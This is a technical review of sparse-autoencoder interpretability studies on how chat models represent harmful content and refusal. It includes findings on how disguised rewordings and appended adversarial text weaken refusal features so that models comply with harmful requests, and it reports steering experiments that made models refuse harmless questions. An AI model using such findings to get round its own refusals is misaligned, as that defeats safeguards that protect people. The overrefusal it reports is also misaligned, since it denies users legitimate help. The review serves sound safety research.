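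Suppose a feature's average activation is a constant, plus h if the prompt is harmful, plus r if the model refuses. Different comparisons then measure h, r, or a combination of the two.

| Comparison | Expected difference |
|---|---|
| Refused harmful prompts and answered harmless prompts | h + r |
| Refused harmful prompts and answered harmful prompts | r |
| Refused harmless prompts and answered harmless prompts | r |
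| Answered harmful prompts and answered harmless prompts | h |

In the first comparison, a feature with h = 5 and r = 0 gets the same score as one with h = 0 and r = 5. Selecting features by their closeness to the refusal direction doesn't solve this problem, because that direction comes from the same kind of comparison.

Joad and colleagues calculated a reference direction at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B from 11,872 refused harmful prompts and 8,048 answered harmless ones. Directions calculated from small samples of the same two groups had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the reference. When both the refused and the answered prompts in the samples were harmless, the average was only 0.10. The usual refusal direction for this model therefore seems to reflect harmful content much more than refusal in general.

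Noise alone does not explain the low value, since directions from separate samples of refused and answered harmless prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.77. The simple model is also incomplete. It predicts the same direction for refusals of harmful and harmless prompts, but the direction from refused and answered harmful prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.28 with the direction from harmless ones. The language model may refuse the two kinds of prompt differently, or the refused and answered prompts may differ in topic even within each kind.

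A feature's label may not show whether the feature concerns harm or refusal. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label features from the prompts that activated them most strongly, and the same feature received different labels in different datasets. GPT-4's label for feature 7137 was about missing input in the combined data, but about malware and doxxing (publishing someone's private information) in a set of prompts about crime. Both labels may be correct for the prompts that GPT-4 saw. Testing the feature on harmless prompts about the same topic, and on harmful prompts that the model answers, is safer than relying on its label.

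### Features common to eleven kinds of refusal

We might expect a feature related to refusal itself to appear across many kinds of refused request. Joad and colleagues tested eleven categories, including hate speech, help with crime, requests too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. For each category, they ranked the 16,384 features of a Gemma Scope SAE by the difference in firing rate and kept the top 1,000. They report that 878 features appear in all eleven lists at layer 9, 893 at layer 20 and 882 at layer 31, and conclude that the categories share a core of refusal features.

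These counts conflict with the paper's tables of overlap between pairs of categories. A feature in all eleven lists is also in any two of them, so the number common to all eleven can't exceed the smallest overlap between two lists, which is 787 at layer 9, 767 at layer 20 and 731 at layer 31. If the tables are right, the reported counts are too high. Any two lists still share far more than the 61 features we would expect from two random lists of 1,000.

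The comparison group could explain some of this overlap, because ten of the eleven categories use harmless prompts from the same pool. Let H_s and H_t be a feature's firing rates on the refused prompts in two of these categories, and let B be its rate on the shared harmless prompts. The feature's two scores are then H_s − B and H_t − B. If the three rates vary independently across features with the same variance v, the scores have a covariance of v and a variance of 2v each. Their correlation is therefore 0.5, even though the firing rates on the two sets of refused prompts are unrelated. A feature that rarely fires on the shared pool, perhaps because those prompts have an unusual style, gets a higher score in every category that uses it.

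The eleventh category is a useful check because it comes from XSTest, which has its own harmless prompts. At layer 20, its list shares an average of 910 features with the other ten. The hate speech list, which uses the shared pool of harmless prompts, averages 911. So the shared pool is probably not the main cause of the overlap, though all the lists still come from comparing refused prompts with harmless ones that the model answered.

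Tied scores are another possible cause of the overlap. At a single token position, most of the 16,384 features may not fire on any of the prompts in a category, so they score zero. Joad and colleagues say they selected only features with positive scores, but every list contains exactly 1,000 features. If only 250 had positive scores and the software filled the other 750 places with zero-scoring features in numerical order, any two lists would share more than 700 features for that reason alone. Counting the positive scores in each list would show whether this happened.

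Surprisingly, the feature overlap at layer 20 also doesn't match the similarity between refusal directions. The directions for XSTest and for incomplete requests are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.06, yet their lists share 849 features. The directions for help with crime and for another set of safety-related requests have a cosine similarity of 0.89, but their lists share only 789. The lists don't account for how strongly features fire, which may explain part of this. Still, overlap between such long lists is weak evidence for a shared refusal mechanism.

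A better baseline would come from randomly relabeling the prompts in each category as refused or answered and rebuilding the lists. If the rebuilt lists also shared about 800 features, the selection procedure would produce most of the overlap.

### Refusal features in base and chat models

Many public SAEs were trained on base models. Galichin and colleagues tested whether such SAEs can still capture refusal in chat models. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 15 of the base Gemma 2 2B and applied it to the base and chat versions. For each version, they selected the 64 features with the largest difference in mean activation between harmful and harmless prompts.

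Five features were in both selections, far more than the 0.06 expected by uniform chance. Still, most of the features that distinguish harmful prompts differ between the base and chat models. Galichin and colleagues call this change "feature drift" and argue that chat training mainly changes when existing features fire, rather than creating new ones.

The comparison has a confounder, because the chat model was read at the last token of its chat template and the base model at a line break after the request. Features at these tokens could differ even if training had changed nothing. Reading both models at the last word of the request would help to separate the effect of training from the effect of token position.

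The chat features also represent refusal better. The best weighted sum of their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the chat model's refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the features selected in the base model. Intervening with the chat features' sum also affected refusal much more. But the 64 chat features account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51² = 0.26). Rewording a prompt could therefore remove much of the refusal direction without changing any of the 64 features.

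A base-model SAE is usable for comparing direct and reworded requests if it reconstructs the chat model's activations well. The features should be selected and their labels checked on the chat model, since the labels may describe what made the features fire before chat training.

### Separate sets for harm and refusal

Yeo and colleagues tried to separate features for harmful content from features for refusal. They took seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm, that the models refused more than 80% of the time. They then used their combined method to select features for each category. The features selected in all seven categories became the refusal set, which had seven features in Gemma and 10 in Llama. The remaining features for each category became its harm set.

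The method counts features that appear in all seven categories as refusal features, because fraud and violence involve different harms but lead to the same kind of reply. This is reasonable, but a feature for harmful requests in general would also appear in all seven and be counted as a refusal feature. Some features in the harm sets were also shared, including ones for violence, legal terminology and consequences. Yeo and colleagues suggest there may be further steps between recognising harm and refusing.

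Reversing the harm features' activations and multiplying them by three reduced the refusal features' activations by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to random feature sets 100 times larger reduced them by 5% and 19%, respectively. This supports the view that harm features activate refusal features, though the margin over random features is smaller in Llama.

Harm and refusal features also tend to fire at different tokens. Harm features often respond to a particular word. For example, one feature for risky behaviour fires on "overdosing". Refusal features are strongest on the chat-template tokens at the end of the prompt, so comparing features only at the last token could miss the harm features.

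### Three patterns for a reworded request

Suppose a direct request activates both harm and refusal features, and the model refuses it. A reworded request with the same meaning could produce one of three patterns of feature activation. The predictions below assume that harm features fire mainly in the middle layers, on the words of the request, and that the late layers at the end of the chat template mostly prepare the reply.

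| Features active on the reworded request | Likely reply | Overlap with the direct request in middle layers | Overlap in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and refusal | Refusal | About as high as for an ordinary paraphrase | High |
| Harm only | Answer | About as high as for an ordinary paraphrase | Low |
| Neither | Answer | Lower, but above an unrelated request if the topic is clear | Low |

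Researchers can't use the late layers to tell the second pattern from the third, because the model answers in both cases. They can use the middle layers, but only if they look specifically at harm features. Even if the model doesn't recognise the danger in a disguised request about a chemical, that request might share chemistry features with the direct one, which could keep the overall Jaccard index fairly high.

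High overlap in the late layers is also ambiguous. A request about fraud and one about violence may have similar features there because the model is about to refuse both. The unrelated request used for comparison should therefore be one that the model also refuses. If the direct request overlaps at least as much with the unrelated request as with the reworded one, the late-layer overlap probably reflects the refusal rather than the content.

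The boundary between middle and late layers is not sharp. Yeo and colleagues took their refusal directions from layer 15 of Gemma's 26 layers and layer 11 of Llama's 32. In Gemma, layers 12 to 16 supplied the most selected features. Refusal features may therefore already be active in the middle of the model. Plotting each set's average activation by layer is more informative than assuming where one stage ends and the next begins.

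A fourth combination, refusal features without harm features, is possible if the model declines because it can't interpret the request. Joad and colleagues found that the direction for incomplete requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the direction for a general set of harmful requests. An obscure euphemism might lead to a clarifying question, which some classifiers would count as a refusal even though the model had not detected any harm.

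### Disguised and explicit versions of harmful requests

Yeo and colleagues came closest to testing these patterns when they compared disguised harmful requests with explicit versions. The disguised requests came from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset of harmful requests that a language model has reworded to look harmless. Gemma and Llama each complied with about 70% of the disguised requests. Yeo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the requests clearly harmful without changing their meaning.

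Gemma refused only 38% of the explicit versions and Llama only 42%, and the analysis excludes the rest. The next table shows how much lower the activations were on the disguised version than on the explicit one.

| Model | Response to the disguised version | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Complied | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma | Refused | 18% | 30% |
| Llama | Complied | 40% | 10% |
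| Llama | Refused | 10% | 5% |

Llama fits the second pattern best. When it complied, its harm features were only slightly weaker than on the explicit version, while its refusal features were 40% weaker. In Gemma, the harm features also fell by about half, which puts it between the second and third patterns. But they fell by 30% even when Gemma refused, so a partial loss of harm features does not always prevent refusal.

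Yeo and colleagues trace the large differences in Gemma's harm features mainly to the final chat tokens. They also suggest that disguised requests often replace the harmful verb, and that SAE features can be sensitive to the specific words that activate them. This sensitivity would matter for euphemisms, which replace those words.

These averages don't show how many requests followed each pattern. A 50% fall could mean that activation fell by half on every request, or that it fell to zero on half of them. In the rows where the model complied, every pair was selected to have one refused request and one answered request, so we would expect features that track refusal to differ between the two. We therefore can't use these figures to estimate how often disguising a request weakens its refusal features. However, the smaller changes in the other rows make it unlikely that every rewording would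 have the same effect.

The explicit versions may also have changed the meaning. Some of the published examples add words such as "illegally" or "unauthorized", and in one, a project presented as data analysis becomes openly illicit. A model could respond differently because the explicit version states a harmful purpose that the original left open.

Yeo and colleagues also trained a linear probe on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, then applied it to disguised harmful requests that the models had answered. A probe on the residual-stream vector classified 97% of these as harmful in Llama and 48% in Gemma. The Llama result doesn't establish that the model represents the disguised requests as harmful, because a random control classified 99% of them as harmful, and the probe may classify nearly everything that way. Testing it on harmless requests with similar disguises would show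 whether it does.

A probe that used only refusal features classified 85% of the answered requests in Gemma and 66% in Llama as harmless, which matches the models' decisions to answer them. It still correctly classified 88% of plainly worded harmful requests in Gemma and 83% in Llama.

### The same request in a different context

Rewording a request changes both its words and its tone, so either could cause a difference in features. Adding context while leaving the request unchanged avoids this problem, because any difference in features at the request's words must come from the context.

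Yeo and colleagues added adversarial text after harmful requests, which lowered the refusal features' activations by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. Later text can't affect earlier tokens, so the activations of all features on the words of the request must have stayed the same, including those of the harm features that fire there. The refusal features therefore weakened while the harm features remained active at the original words. This doesn't show that information about the harm still reached the end of the prompt.

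Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, studied the request's own words. They placed 404 harmful requests in five adversarial contexts each, giving 2,020 pairs of requests with and without context. At one middle layer in each of four models, they averaged every feature's activation over the words of the request and calculated the difference within each pair:

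d = average without context − average with context

They removed features that changed in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably responded to the format of the prompts. They applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the rest, which checks whether the differences tend to go in one direction, and corrected for the large number of features. They then ranked the significant features by their median change divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

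Topic is less likely to affect this selection than a comparison of harmful and harmless prompts, because both versions contain the same request. The features could still respond to the style of the added context. A feature for a style that occurs in three of the five contexts would change in about 60% of pairs and pass the 95% filter. Even irrelevant context changed many features in Mei and Ma's experiments. Placing harmless requests in the same contexts would help distinguish changes related to harm from general effects of context.

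Some evidence suggests that the selected features reflect more than format. When Assogba and colleagues used them to make the models safer, the intervention also worked against types of attack they had not used to select the features, including ones that reword the request. But stronger interventions tended to make the models worse at following ordinary instructions, so some of the features may relate to following instructions in general. Effective interventions often needed tens or hundreds of features, many more than in the small refusal sets in Yeo and colleagues' study.

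### Applying the results to euphemisms

Together, these four studies support the idea that harm features and refusal features can change separately, but none compares direct requests with euphemistic ones while keeping everything else the same. Yeo and colleagues' disguised requests include changes of framing and stated purpose, and Assogba and colleagues keep the request's wording fixed when they select features. Joad and colleagues compare categories of request, while Galichin and colleagues compare two versions of a model. The studies don't show how often a euphemism changes one set of features without the other, or at which layer this begins.

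The results are even less informative about everyday euphemisms such as "let Anna go". Neither the euphemism nor its direct version asks for anything harmful, so refusal features would not be expected to differ, and finding no difference would be uninformative. The methods are still useful for comparing such sentences if features for job loss replace the harm features.

A direct test for harmful requests would need four prompts per item: a harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic, each in direct and euphemistic wording. Human judges would check that the two wordings mean the same thing. Researchers could then use the harmless prompts to subtract the effect of tone, as in this invented example of a harm feature's average activation.

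| Wording | Harmful request | Harmless request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Euphemistic | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The feature distinguishes harmful from harmless requests much less well in euphemistic wording, where the difference in activation between them falls from 5 to 2. Its activation on the harmful request drops only from 6 to 5, but its activation on the harmless request rises from 1 to 3, perhaps because the feature responds to evasive language.

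Researchers should select the features using other prompts and keep every item, however the model responds. They can then measure the harm features at the key words and at the end of the request, measure the refusal features at the end of the chat template, and count how many items follow each pattern. If the model refuses the direct version and answers the euphemistic one, active harm features on the euphemistic version would suggest that the model represented the request as harmful but did not refuse. Inactive harm features would be harder to interpret, since feature splitting or absorption could also explain them.

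## Testing what a shared feature represents and does

A feature that is active on both "The company fired Anna last week" and "The company let Anna go last week" may represent the loss of a job, or it may respond to companies, the past tense or the style of news reports. Testing the feature on new texts helps distinguish these possibilities. To find out whether the feature affects what the model writes, researchers have to change its activation while the model is running.

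### Karne's test of feature labels

A feature labeled "political leaders" should fire on a sentence about a president in any wording or language. To test such predictions in Gemma-3-27B, Karne took the content features that English sentences shared with their Russian paraphrases and counted how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
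|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the two Serbian versions average 30.1%, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. Some of this gap comes from how Karne chose the features. Each had to fire on one English and one Russian version, which favors other English and Russian versions, so Karne treats the differences between languages as upper bounds.

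The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem because neither script was used in the selection. The words are the same in both, yet at layer 53 the features failed to fire on the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one (95% interval 1.23–1.48). One feature labelled "political leaders" fired on a sentence in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version.

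A manual check of a sample found that the labels were mostly accurate for the passages that activated the features most strongly. The labels didn't show how widely the features responded beyond those passages. Including the features whose labels described form made almost no difference to the results, so the labels were little help in predicting misses.

Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of a language that the model saw most often in training. About 40–45% of the pages in a large web collection are in English, 6–7% are in Russian and less than 0.3% are in Serbian. If frequency is the reason, a job-loss feature should miss rare euphemisms more often than common ones such as "let go", but the data include no test of this.

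The English paraphrase column is the most useful baseline for euphemisms. If job-loss features missed 8% of neutral paraphrases and 25% of euphemisms, the 17-point difference would need an explanation. The test also needs unrelated sentences, on which a job-loss feature should stay inactive, because a feature that fires on every text would have a miss rate of zero.

### Features that respond to a few words

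Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing ordinary text with passages in which a model works through a problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such features respond to reasoning or only to words that often accompany it, such as "wait" and "let".

For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, one study took the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two kinds of text. It then inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature into ordinary text. This raised average activation by at least 0.2 standard deviations for between 45% and 90% of the features.

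That threshold is low, and Ma and colleagues counted the largest effect from several ways of inserting the words. With a threshold of 0.8, the share was between 23% and 66% in the 14 combinations of the main experiments. Even then, a few words were often enough to activate a supposed reasoning feature.

For 248 features that passed this test, a language model guessed what each one responded to. It then wrote ordinary text meant to activate the feature and reworded reasoning passages meant to keep it inactive. None qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of textbook explanations.

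This second test is very strict. The language model had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, so almost any feature might fail. Running the same search on a feature with a well-established meaning, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would show how much failure to expect.

Ma and colleagues also explain mathematically why an SAE might favour such cues. They write the model's vector on a reasoning passage as

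h = a v + b g

where v is a fixed direction for a cue word and g is spread over many other directions and varies from text to text. If all the directions are perpendicular, minimising the reconstruction loss plus the older sparsity loss shrinks each component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero.

Suppose λ is 0.6, which gives a cutoff of 0.3. The cue has a strength of 1, and the rest of the vector has a length of about 1, spread over 100 directions. The cue keeps an activation of 0.7. The other components are typically around 0.1, below the cutoff, so nearly all of them become zero. The code therefore contains almost nothing except the cue, even though the cue and the rest contributed equally to the vector. A trained SAE is more complicated than this, so the calculation only suggests a possible cause.

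The word "fired" could be a cue of this kind, while the rest of what a model represents about a dismissal varies from one sentence to another. But a response to the word is not always a mistake, because inserting "fired" into a text about a company changes its content. A better test uses the same words in another sense. A feature that is active on "fired Anna" and "let Anna go", but not on "fired the cannon" or "let the rope go", is a good candidate for representing job loss.

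### Content that a text leaves unnamed

Euphemisms avoid the plain word for a subject, as do players of the party game Taboo, who must describe a word without using five related ones. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game with 194 Italian cards.

In one condition, they tried to suppress the forbidden words by changing the model's internal state. For each forbidden word on a card, they gave Gemma-3-4b-it an Italian sentence meaning "The forbidden word is …" and found the SAE feature most active on that word. While the model described the card's target, they pushed its residual stream away from the average direction of those features. The prompt for the description did not mention the forbidden words.

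Only 55.7% of the descriptions written under suppression followed the rules, compared with 34.0% without any intervention and 91.2% when the prompt listed the forbidden words. People could guess the target from 31% of the descriptions written under suppression and 23% of those written with the forbidden words in the prompt, though these samples were small.

The model could therefore still convey related content after Candussio and colleagues pushed it away from the features for the forbidden words. Other features may carry that content, or the push may have been too weak. Some of the descriptions also switched language, which could avoid an Italian word while keeping its meaning. Pushing the model away from random features by the same amount would show how much of the rise from 34.0% to 55.7% came from disturbing the model in general.

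The features were chosen using sentences that contain the word, so these results don't show whether they would activate on text that only implies its meaning. Such features may track the word more than the idea. It would therefore be risky to conclude that a model missed the dismissal in "let Anna go" just because its "fired" feature was inactive.

A researcher could also use Taboo cards for a direct test. They could find the features that fire when a text names the target word, then check whether those features fire on human descriptions that never name it. Descriptions of other targets would be the baseline.

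### Attribution, ablation and steering

A feature can represent job loss accurately without affecting the model's answer. Three methods help to measure its effect.

Attribution estimates a feature's effect by multiplying a change in its activation by the output's sensitivity to that feature. Yeo and colleagues used this method to select refusal features. It can estimate the effects of thousands of features at once, but it assumes that the sensitivity stays constant as the activation changes.

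Ablation removes the feature's contribution from the residual stream. If feature i has activation a_i and direction d_i, the new vector is

x′ = x − a_i d_i

Steering adds the direction to the vector, or sets the activation to a chosen value c:

x′ = x + (c − a_i) d_i

Some researchers instead replace the whole vector with the SAE's edited reconstruction, which also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. They then need a comparison run with the unedited reconstruction, because losing that information could change the output even without the edit.

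The methods can give different results for the same feature. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is the sum of two features' activations, a₁ + a₂, capped at 1, and both activations are 1 on a harmful request.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Attribution for feature 1 | Estimated effect of 0 |
| Ablate feature 1 | Refusal stays at 1 |
| Ablate both features | Refusal falls from 1 to 0 |
| Add feature 1 to a prompt with neither feature | Refusal rises from 0 to 1 |

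Two features can add to an output that is capped at a maximum, with either feature alone enough to reach it. When both are active, attribution gives each one 0 because a small change in either leaves the sum above the maximum. Ablating one also has no effect because the other is sufficient. An ablation that changes the output shows that the output depended on the feature for that prompt, but an ablation that changes nothing does not show that the feature was irrelevant.

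Steering can show that a feature is able to produce a behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour this way, especially if the researcher raises the activation far above its usual range.

To test a feature shared by the two sentences about Anna, a researcher could follow each sentence with the question "Does Anna still work at the company?" and ablate the feature. If the probability of "No" falls by a similar amount for both sentences, the feature has a similar effect in both. If it falls only for the sentence with "fired", the model may use other information to answer after the one with "let go".

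### Choosing controls

Almost any large change to the residual stream alters the output, so an intervention needs a comparison with random features. The random features must be active on the prompt. In an SAE with 16,384 features and about 90 active at a token, a random set of 200 contains about one active feature. Ablating that set removes almost nothing, so it is a poor control for ablating 200 features chosen because they are active.

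The two changes to the residual stream should also be the same size. A researcher can measure the length of the vector that each ablation removes and choose random active features for which that length matches the shared feature's. For steering, the researcher can add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector.

Finally, the researcher should test the model on unrelated tasks to see whether the change has damaged it more broadly. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with three of their candidate reasoning features, at twice each feature's maximum activation. One feature lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model may often have failed to produce a usable answer, and the drop is not good evidence that the feature represented reasoning.

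### Changes that recur in one direction

A feature that changes in the same way under many rewordings can show what the rewording does to the representation. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma introduce the redistribution sensitivity score to find such features. For a feature f and an altered prompt x_v, the change from the original prompt x₀ is

δ = a_f(x_v) − a_f(x₀)

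They calculate the average size of this change over several altered versions. They also calculate its recurrence, the share of versions in which the change exceeds a small threshold, and its consistency, the share of those changes that go in the more common direction. They use the score to select the features with the largest average changes among those that meet minimums for recurrence and consistency. In this invented example, both minimums are 0.8.

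| Feature | Changes in five versions | Average size | Recurrence | Consistency | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | +2, +3, +2, +1, −0.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Workplaces | +4, −4, +5, −3, +4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | No |
| Legal terms | +6, 0, 0, 0, +5 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | No |

The workplace feature changes the most, but it rises in some cases and falls in others. The politeness feature changes less and nearly always rises, as we might expect if the rewordings were euphemisms.

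Mei and Ma used this score to find that changes of context or format had larger effects than small edits in all 27 SAEs, and for each of the 1,000 prompts when they averaged over the SAEs. On altered versions that they had not used for selection, the chosen features moved in the expected direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for random features from the same pool of strongly changing ones. The selection therefore helps, although large changes often recur without it.

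They then measured how much each of these features contributed to changes in the scores of their harmful-prompt classifiers, whose weights they kept fixed. A feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its change in activation.

| Features compared | Gemma, mean contribution | Llama, mean contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the redistribution score | 0.240 | 0.370 |
| Similar weights, but not selected by the score | 0.022 | 0.022 |
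| Largest weights in the classifier | 0.110 | 0.188 |

The features have similar weights, so the difference in contribution must come from how their activations change. The score selects features whose activations change a lot, which makes the contrast between the first two rows less surprising. The last row is a more demanding comparison, and there the selected features contributed about twice as much.

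It is also useful to compare these features with ones selected for a different kind of alteration. In Gemma, features selected for the same kind of alteration accounted for 43.0% of the total contribution, and those selected for a different kind accounted for 32.6%. In Llama, the figures were 56.2% and 43.5%. Some features therefore seem to react to one kind of alteration in particular, but many react to several.

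Whether a change reverses the classifier's decision also depends on how close the original prompt's score was to the cutoff. If a harmful request scores 0.2 above the cutoff, a fall of 0.3 reverses the decision, but if it scores 2.0 above, the same fall does not. Mei and Ma used the original distance from the cutoff to predict which prompts the classifier would repeatedly misjudge after alteration. In 86.3% of comparisons for Gemma, this distance ranked a repeatedly misjudged prompt as riskier than one that wasn't. Subtracting the selected features' contributions raised this figure to 93.5%, and raised Llama's from 90.1% to 95.8%.

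None of these results shows that the features change what the language models do, because the models never use the classifiers' scores. To test this, a researcher would have to reset the same features in the residual stream while the model runs, then check whether its reply changes.

### Features upstream of refusal

A feature that becomes active just before the model writes "I cannot help" may be part of a refusal without explaining why it began. One way to look for earlier causes is to start from the refusal direction r at a later layer and measure how strongly the residual stream there points along it:

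R = x_later · r

The gradient g of R with respect to an earlier layer's vector shows which small changes at that layer would increase R most. The score for feature i at that layer is d_i · g. A positive score predicts that adding the feature will move the model towards refusal.

Unlike attribution, this score doesn't depend on the feature's activation, so researchers can use it to find features that are inactive on the prompt. For "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?", a feature for violence might have a high score because the model would be more likely to refuse if it represented the question as violent. Researchers can test this by adding the feature at a typical strength and comparing the effect with that of adding random features. Because the gradient describes only small changes, its predictions are most useful for prompts that the model is already close to refusing.

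Yeo and colleagues found that reversing harm features roughly halved the activation of refusal features, which is further evidence that some harm features lie upstream of refusal. For a euphemistic request, this search could find harm features that would trigger a refusal if active. A researcher could then check whether the direct wording activates them.

### What amplifying refusal costs

If a feature controls only the decision to refuse harmful requests, amplifying it should leave other abilities intact. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They collected the features that were active while the model refused one dangerous request, amplified the candidates, and chose the feature that increased refusals most consistently. They then held its activation at 10 or 12.

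| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Accuracy on MMLU | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Activation held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Activation held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The first two columns use prompts from the WildGuard collection. MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

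Amplifying the feature made the model refuse both safe and unsafe requests more often, but did not improve its ability to distinguish between them. The gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe requests was 52 percentage points without steering, 50 at the lower setting and 28 at the higher one.

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so refusals can't explain the fall in accuracy. When they amplified a feature for philosophy instead, accuracy also fell, sometimes by more, so the damage is not specific to the refusal feature. It may come from holding a feature at a high value on every token, including those where it would normally be inactive.

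A similar intervention on Llama 3.1 8B also increased refusals and reduced accuracy. These results suggest that the selected features can cause refusals, but they don't show that the features represent only refusal.

### Changing the wording of a refusal

A feature can also affect how a model refuses rather than whether it does. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) studied this in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The model tends to use phrases such as "as a language model" when it declines questions about its hidden instructions, and to warn about danger or illegality when it declines harmful requests.

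At layer 20, they calculated the average difference between the vectors for harmful requests and ordinary questions. They added this direction to the vectors for ten questions about the model's instructions. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of terms from a list about harm, danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size produced rates between 1.13 and 2.16.

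The list also includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the rise reflects more formulaic refusals. In the reverse experiment, adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests changed the wording much less.

When Khindkar and Povarova raised SAE features associated with harmful requests, the model refused 8 of 50 ordinary questions. In one case, it called learning Spanish "potentially dangerous". Raising features associated with questions about the model produced 7 refusals in a different style, and raising random features produced none in 150 trials.

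In the ablation experiments, removing features associated with one category mainly weakened refusals in that category. The effects varied with depth and were less specific at a late layer. For questions about the model, ablation often replaced a formal refusal with a softer deflection. The tests used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

The features that best separated harmful requests from ordinary questions also changed with depth. At layer 9, many concerned procedures, such as step-by-step guides, while at layer 31 they included apologies and warnings. But the harmful prompts mostly asked for instructions and the ordinary ones asked factual questions, so the layer 9 features may reflect the form of the request rather than an early stage of refusal.

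If a direct request and a euphemistic one activate few of the same refusal features, the model could be refusing both in different words. Recording whether it refuses separately from how it words the refusal would reveal this.

### Simpler ways to detect a concept

An SAE may not be the best tool when the only question is whether a model represents a particular concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods in *AXBENCH*, using instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of two layers in each model, they took 500 concepts from SAE feature labels and used GPT-4o mini to write texts that expressed them.

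One of the simplest methods was difference in means, which finds a direction for a concept from texts with and without it, the same way the refusal direction was found. The method scores each token in a new text by taking the dot product of the token's vector and this direction, then uses the highest score for the whole text. The test texts included difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense, as "let the rope go" would in a test for job loss.

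Methods such as difference in means detected concepts best. Prompting worked best for steering the model towards a concept, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

This result may not justify a general conclusion about SAEs, because the supervised methods had 144 labelled examples per concept, while the SAE's features were learned without labels. Wu and colleagues partly addressed this by testing another version of the SAE method that used the labelled examples to choose the best feature. The examples were also cheap to generate, at less than one cent for all 144.

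A second objection is that the concepts came from feature labels. If a label is too broad, its feature can miss examples of the stated concept even if it represents something narrower well, as Karne's results show. The SAE method also used only one feature per concept, which puts it at a disadvantage when a dictionary splits the concept across several features or a more specific feature absorbs it. Combining several features might work better.

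The results may also depend on the task. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which SAEs offered one of the best tradeoffs between stopping a model from writing regular expressions in code and preserving its other abilities.

A linear probe is better when the concept is known in advance and labelled examples are available. To study "let Anna go", a researcher could train a probe at each layer on plain sentences about dismissals and on sentences about other events at work, then test it on euphemisms and on literal uses of the same words. The probe doesn't need a public SAE suite, and feature splitting, activation thresholds and reconstruction errors can't affect it.

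An SAE is more useful than a probe when nobody knows what two prompts have in common. Its active features might represent concepts the researcher had not thought to probe for, such as politeness, legal risk or sympathy. The researcher can then train a probe for each promising concept to check whether it is present in both prompts.

Probes can also rely on misleading cues, and they can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether a probe's direction affects the answer, researchers can change the residual stream along that direction, using the same controls as for an SAE feature.
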